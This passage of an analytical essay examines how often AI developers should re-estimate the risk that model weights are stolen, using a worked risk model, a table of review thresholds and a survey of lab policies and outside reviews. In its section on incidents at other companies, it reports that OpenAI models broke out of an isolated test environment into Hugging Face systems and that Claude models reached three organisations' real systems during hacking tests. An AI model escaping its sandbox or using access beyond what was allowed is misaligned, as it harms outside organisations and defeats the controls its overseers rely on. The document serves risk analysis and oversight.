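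The size of such a jump is also getting harder to measure. Model 2, Anthropic's unreleased internal model, is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's index of general capability, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to only about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in capability. A developer in that position could repeat its tests every month and keep getting the same value for H while the true value rose.

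H can rise without a new model, for example when somebody publishes better software for running hacking agents. T can also rise even if nothing changes at the developer. Anthropic finds that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, so more of them can make a serious attempt.

Changes inside the company are easier to overlook because each one is small. A new data centre or fifty new researchers may add only a few routes to the weights. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all its regular-clearance staff, partly because the company was growing. Growth also affects who can reach the weights, but it has no launch date to prompt a review of the estimate.

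The estimate for a given model should usually fall as it ages. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, so much of the marginal harm from stealing a model may disappear within a year of its release. The developer's total risk doesn't fall in the same way if the developer keeps replacing that model with a better one.

### How quickly the example goes wrong

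The company in the earlier worked example had a total risk of 4 in 10,000 a year and a tolerance of 10 in 10,000. Suppose that H doubles every 6 months, as the company trains better models, and T doubles every 12 months, as attackers improve. These rates are invented and apply equally to criminals, insiders and states. After t months, the yearly risk in 10,000ths is

4 × 2^(t/6) × 2^(t/12) = 4 × 2^(t/4)

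because 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The risk therefore doubles every 4 months, faster than either of its parts. It reaches the tolerance when 2^(t/4) = 10/4, which gives

t = 4 × log₂(2.5) ≈ 5.3 months

After 8 months the risk is 16 in 10,000, and after 12 months it is 32 in 10,000. A company that reviewed its estimate once a year would be above its limit for more than six months without knowing it, and by the time of the review the risk would be over three times the limit.

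The original figure of 4 in 10,000 a year was also too low for the first year as a whole, because it is correct only if nothing changes during the year. Averaging the rising risk over 12 months gives about 13 in 10,000, so the company was already over its yearly tolerance when it approved the estimate.

Nobody knows the real growth rates well. The risk would cross the limit after about 4 months if H doubled every 4 months instead of every 6, and after about 8 months if H doubled only once a year. A yearly review would be too late in either case.

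### How short the interval has to be

Finding the problem just before the risk crosses the limit isn't enough, because the company also needs time to do something about it. Call the time until the crossing C, the time needed to act A, and the interval between reviews I. If the company discovers the problem at its next review, its new protections will be ready I + A months from now. They have to be ready before the crossing:

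I + A < C, so I < C − A

A recent case gives a rough idea of how long it can take to act. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. If acting took six weeks (about 1.4 months), the company in the example would need to review its estimate at least every 3.9 months. If it also took a month to write up and approve each review, the interval could be at most 2.9 months.

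Six weeks is probably optimistic for theft. Delaying a release gives a developer time to improve the filters for its customers, but a thief can still take the weights in the meantime. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer has to strengthen the security around the weights, destroy them, or not create them. Moving from SL3 to SL4 could take years. If A is longer than C, then C − A is negative and no interval between estimates is short enough. The developer then has to start work now, based on a forecast, or change its training plans.

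The interval also determines how low the estimate must be for the company to wait safely until the next review. The table uses the same growth rate and six weeks to act.

| Time until the next review | Act now if the estimate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 in 10,000 |
| 3 months | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 6 months | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 12 months | 1.0 in 10,000 |

At 4 in 10,000, the company can wait three months before its next review, but not six. By the three-month review, the risk will have risen to 6.7 in 10,000, with only 2.3 months left before it crosses the company's tolerance. The company should start strengthening its security straight away, even though the estimate will still be well within that tolerance.

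Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, applied a similar idea to capabilities. Its early warning tests were meant to raise an alarm if a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. An estimate of theft risk also needs an alarm level as well as a limit.

Halving the chance of theft delays the crossing by only 4 months. The company's risk drops from 4 to 2 in 10,000, and the crossing moves from 5.3 to 9.3 months away. Because the risk doubles every 4 months, the delay is the same whatever the starting risk. Without further security improvements, the risk will be back at 4 in 10,000 after 4 months.

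If the company instead improves its security just fast enough to keep T constant, the risk grows only as fast as H and crosses the limit after 7.9 months. That is sooner than with the one-off improvement, but both approaches leave the risk at 16 in 10,000 after a year, and steady improvement is better from then on. The risk will still cross the limit eventually unless H stops growing.

### Scheduled reviews and triggers

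The simplest approach is to review the estimate on fixed dates. A schedule catches gradual changes, and nobody has to decide whether anything important has happened. But it doesn't help with sudden events. If an attacker breaks into the network the week after a quarterly review, the company could keep using the old estimate for nearly three months.

A reassessment trigger is an event that calls for a new estimate before the next scheduled one. A planned jump in capability is the easiest trigger to use, because the developer knows when it is about to train a new model. This trigger doesn't cover an old model that becomes more useful because of new tools. It also depends on someone recognising the jump, which is difficult when the tests no longer detect improvements.

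A security breach is an obvious reason to revisit the estimate, but only if the company notices it. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights in its systems as bait to detect intruders. An intruder who knows exactly where the real files are could still avoid the bait. A new attack technique is also a reason to revisit the estimate, but developers learn about techniques that someone has published or used clumsily, while the most capable states keep theirs secret.

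A change in who has access to the weights is another good reason to redo the estimate, for example when a developer starts using another cloud company. If a developer goes from 40 people with access to 400 by approving one request at a time, no single approval looks like a reason to reassess. The developer could catch this gradual growth by setting a cumulative trigger, such as a 25 percent rise in the number of people with access since the last estimate.

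An incident at another company can also be a reason to revisit the estimate. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own records, and nine days later it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests, although the models were supposed to have no internet access.

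That first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed a set that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

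These incidents involved AI models attacking outsiders, not outsiders stealing models, but their timing matters for any reassessment. The January incident happened before the February Risk Report, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it for another seven months. Neither the schedule nor a trigger based on the company's own discoveries had revealed it. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice the next one.

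A developer needs both a schedule and triggers for revisiting the estimate. Triggers can cover sudden events the developer expects to notice, and the schedule can cover slow changes and events that nobody recognised at the time. Scheduled reviews should be frequent enough to satisfy the interval rule even if no trigger goes off.

### How developers' intervals have changed

Early safety policies tied reviews to the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. This usefully makes reviews more frequent when a developer is training faster, but it doesn't prompt a review when attackers improve or security gets worse.

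| Policy | Scheduled review | Events that call for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 3 months | Fourfold growth in effective compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | None | Twofold growth in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold growth in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 6 months of improvements made since training | Fourfold growth in effective compute |
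| OpenAI, April 2025 | None for individual models | A new frontier model for release; a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model is significantly riskier in certain ways |

All these rules cover the danger from models in general, and most are about what the models can do. None specifies how often to estimate the chance of theft.

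Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests in 2024 after finding it difficult to test every three months. It had finished its latest round three days late, and said the delay had made the tests better. It also said the three-month rule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with Risk Reports. It expects to publish one every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December. The first two came out in February and on 14 August, so the actual interval was close to the six-month maximum. At the growth rate in the example, risk would nearly triple in that time.

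Since July 2026, a Risk Report can also leave out changes to Anthropic's models and activities in the 30 days before publication. The company wanted to be thorough without having to include last-minute changes. Mowshowitz says a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. In the example, the risk grows by about 19 percent in a month.

Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis of a model in two situations. The first is when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

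Neither trigger concerns the security of the weights. Under these rules, Anthropic could suffer a serious breach or give a new cloud company access to its weights without having to publish a new analysis before the next Risk Report. It promises to track noteworthy changes in the protections it has described, but generally to report them in the next edition. Anthropic may well reassess theft risk internally after such an event, but the policy doesn't require it to tell anyone outside the company.

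### The rating Anthropic corrected

The August report corrected a rating in the previous one. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August, according to The Next Web, it concluded that the risk in February had been "low", because it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards that was already nine months old.

Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's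 risk assessment.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the testers, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger.

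It was still right to change the rating. Someone who drives home with faulty brakes has taken a bigger risk than they realised, even if they arrive safely. But Anthropic doesn't strictly define "very low" and "low", so outsiders can't tell how much bigger it now thinks the risk was.

Nobody stole weights through this gap, since the contractors were only exchanging messages with the models, but an estimate of theft can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's February report did not include the contractor platforms among the places where misuse could happen, so better tests of the filters on its public service would not have revealed the problem. A developer could carefully estimate the chance of theft from every server on its list and still be badly wrong because it forgot to list one.

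Each review should begin by checking the developer's list of places that hold weights. The developer can compare this list with independent records, such as cloud bills, network traffic and vendor contracts. It should do this before updating any probabilities, because people who start with last year's spreadsheet tend to update only the rows that are already there.

A weight theft would also be harder to investigate. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could reconstruct what the contractors had asked. If the logging had failed on a machine that held weights, there might be no record of what anyone had copied.

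Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". A developer can include that possibility in its estimate. Suppose the company in the example thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that it has overlooked a route to the weights, and that such a route would give criminals a 5 percent chance of theft per year. With the example's 2 percent chance that a theft by criminals leads to serious harm, this adds

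0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

The total rises from 4 to 6 in 10,000. At the same growth rate as before, the company would now cross its limit in just under three months.

### Cost and routine

Frequent reviews take a lot of staff time. Mowshowitz says the August report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that a short deadline can make the work worse. If the same staff assess the risk and fix the problems, every week they spend on a report delays the fixes.

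But a developer doesn't have to redo everything each time. Some inputs change quickly and are easy to check, such as the number of people with access to the weights and the ability of the best open-weight model. A small team could update those every month and recalculate the total. Expensive work, such as laboratory studies and full penetration tests, could follow a slower schedule or wait for a trigger. The monthly figure would be rough, but it would probably be more useful than an older, more careful one, because the risk in the example changes by a factor of eight in a year.

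Reviewers can also fall into the habit of renewing the last conclusion. If they start from "low", they look for reasons to change it, and when the evidence is ambiguous they may not find any strong enough. To counter this, they can write down at each review what evidence would change the answer, and have different people check for it next time. The developer should also compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. If it predicted that H would double in six months and H doubled in three, the next interval should be shorter.

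Reviews are harder to compare if the standard changes between them. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. In May 2026, it narrowed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. There are reasonable arguments for the new wording, but anyone comparing reports from before and after the change might mistake the new rule for a finding about the models. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks they should have to meet a much higher bar to do so, especially when a decision is pending. When a developer changes a threshold, it could report the result under both versions once, so readers can see what difference the change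 made.

### Who checks the reassessment

Anthropic's experts write its Risk Reports, which are normally approved by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy. These people have commercial reasons to prefer a low estimate. About once a year, the company hires a third party to check that it followed its procedures, but the third party doesn't assess whether the conclusions were right.

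For August's assessment of misalignment, Anthropic also asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model made several criticisms in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident the model described as among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't revise the section to address them fully. An AI model can read far more internal material than a human reviewer in the same time, so this is a quick way to catch omissions. The review isn't independent, since Anthropic trained the reviewer, which was assessing models like itself.

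Outside reviewers have been more willing to disagree. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published the review on 8 May, more than two months after the report, and by then Anthropic had a much stronger model.

METR's reviews of the August report also took months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic's low rating was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that stops applying as models improve.

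METR had much more access to private information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That matters for theft because Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 for models past that threshold. METR published its review 113 days after the date it had assessed, and in the example, the risk would have almost doubled in that time.

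Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would help if they can meet that deadline. Another approach is to assess several companies over the same period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks, assessing the risk from AI agents inside each company. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of weight theft. Such an assessment would need reviewers who can test a company's security as well as its models, and it would show whether one developer's estimate is unusually optimistic.

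### Copies that are already gone

Stolen weights can't be recovered, so improving security after a review doesn't reduce the risk from earlier thefts. Suppose the company in the example does its next review after six months. Its combined chance of theft started at 6.5 percent a year and has been rising, so there is about a 4 percent chance that somebody already has a copy. If the review finds that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought, and that a theft has a 3 percent chance of leading to serious harm, the risk of serious harm from a theft that may already have happened is about 12 in 10,000.

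H therefore has to cover everything a thief might do with the copy while it remains useful, including things that aren't possible yet. Suppose a stolen model gives criminals a 0.5 percent chance of causing serious harm in each of the next four months, after which open-weight models catch up. The total is about 2 percent. If someone publishes software after two months that doubles the monthly chance, the total becomes about 3 percent. If there is no new software but open-weight models take eight months to catch up, the total is about 4 percent. An estimate based only on what the model could do on the day of the theft would leave out both possibilities.

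The developer should also keep retired models in the estimate, even if it has deleted their files, because a thief may have copied them earlier. It can drop a model once freely available ones can do the same things. Until then, if a review finds that an old model is unexpectedly dangerous, the developer can still warn the people a thief might attack with it. If the model is good at finding software flaws and the developer has kept a copy, the developer can also use that copy to find the flaws a thief could find with it and get them fixed.
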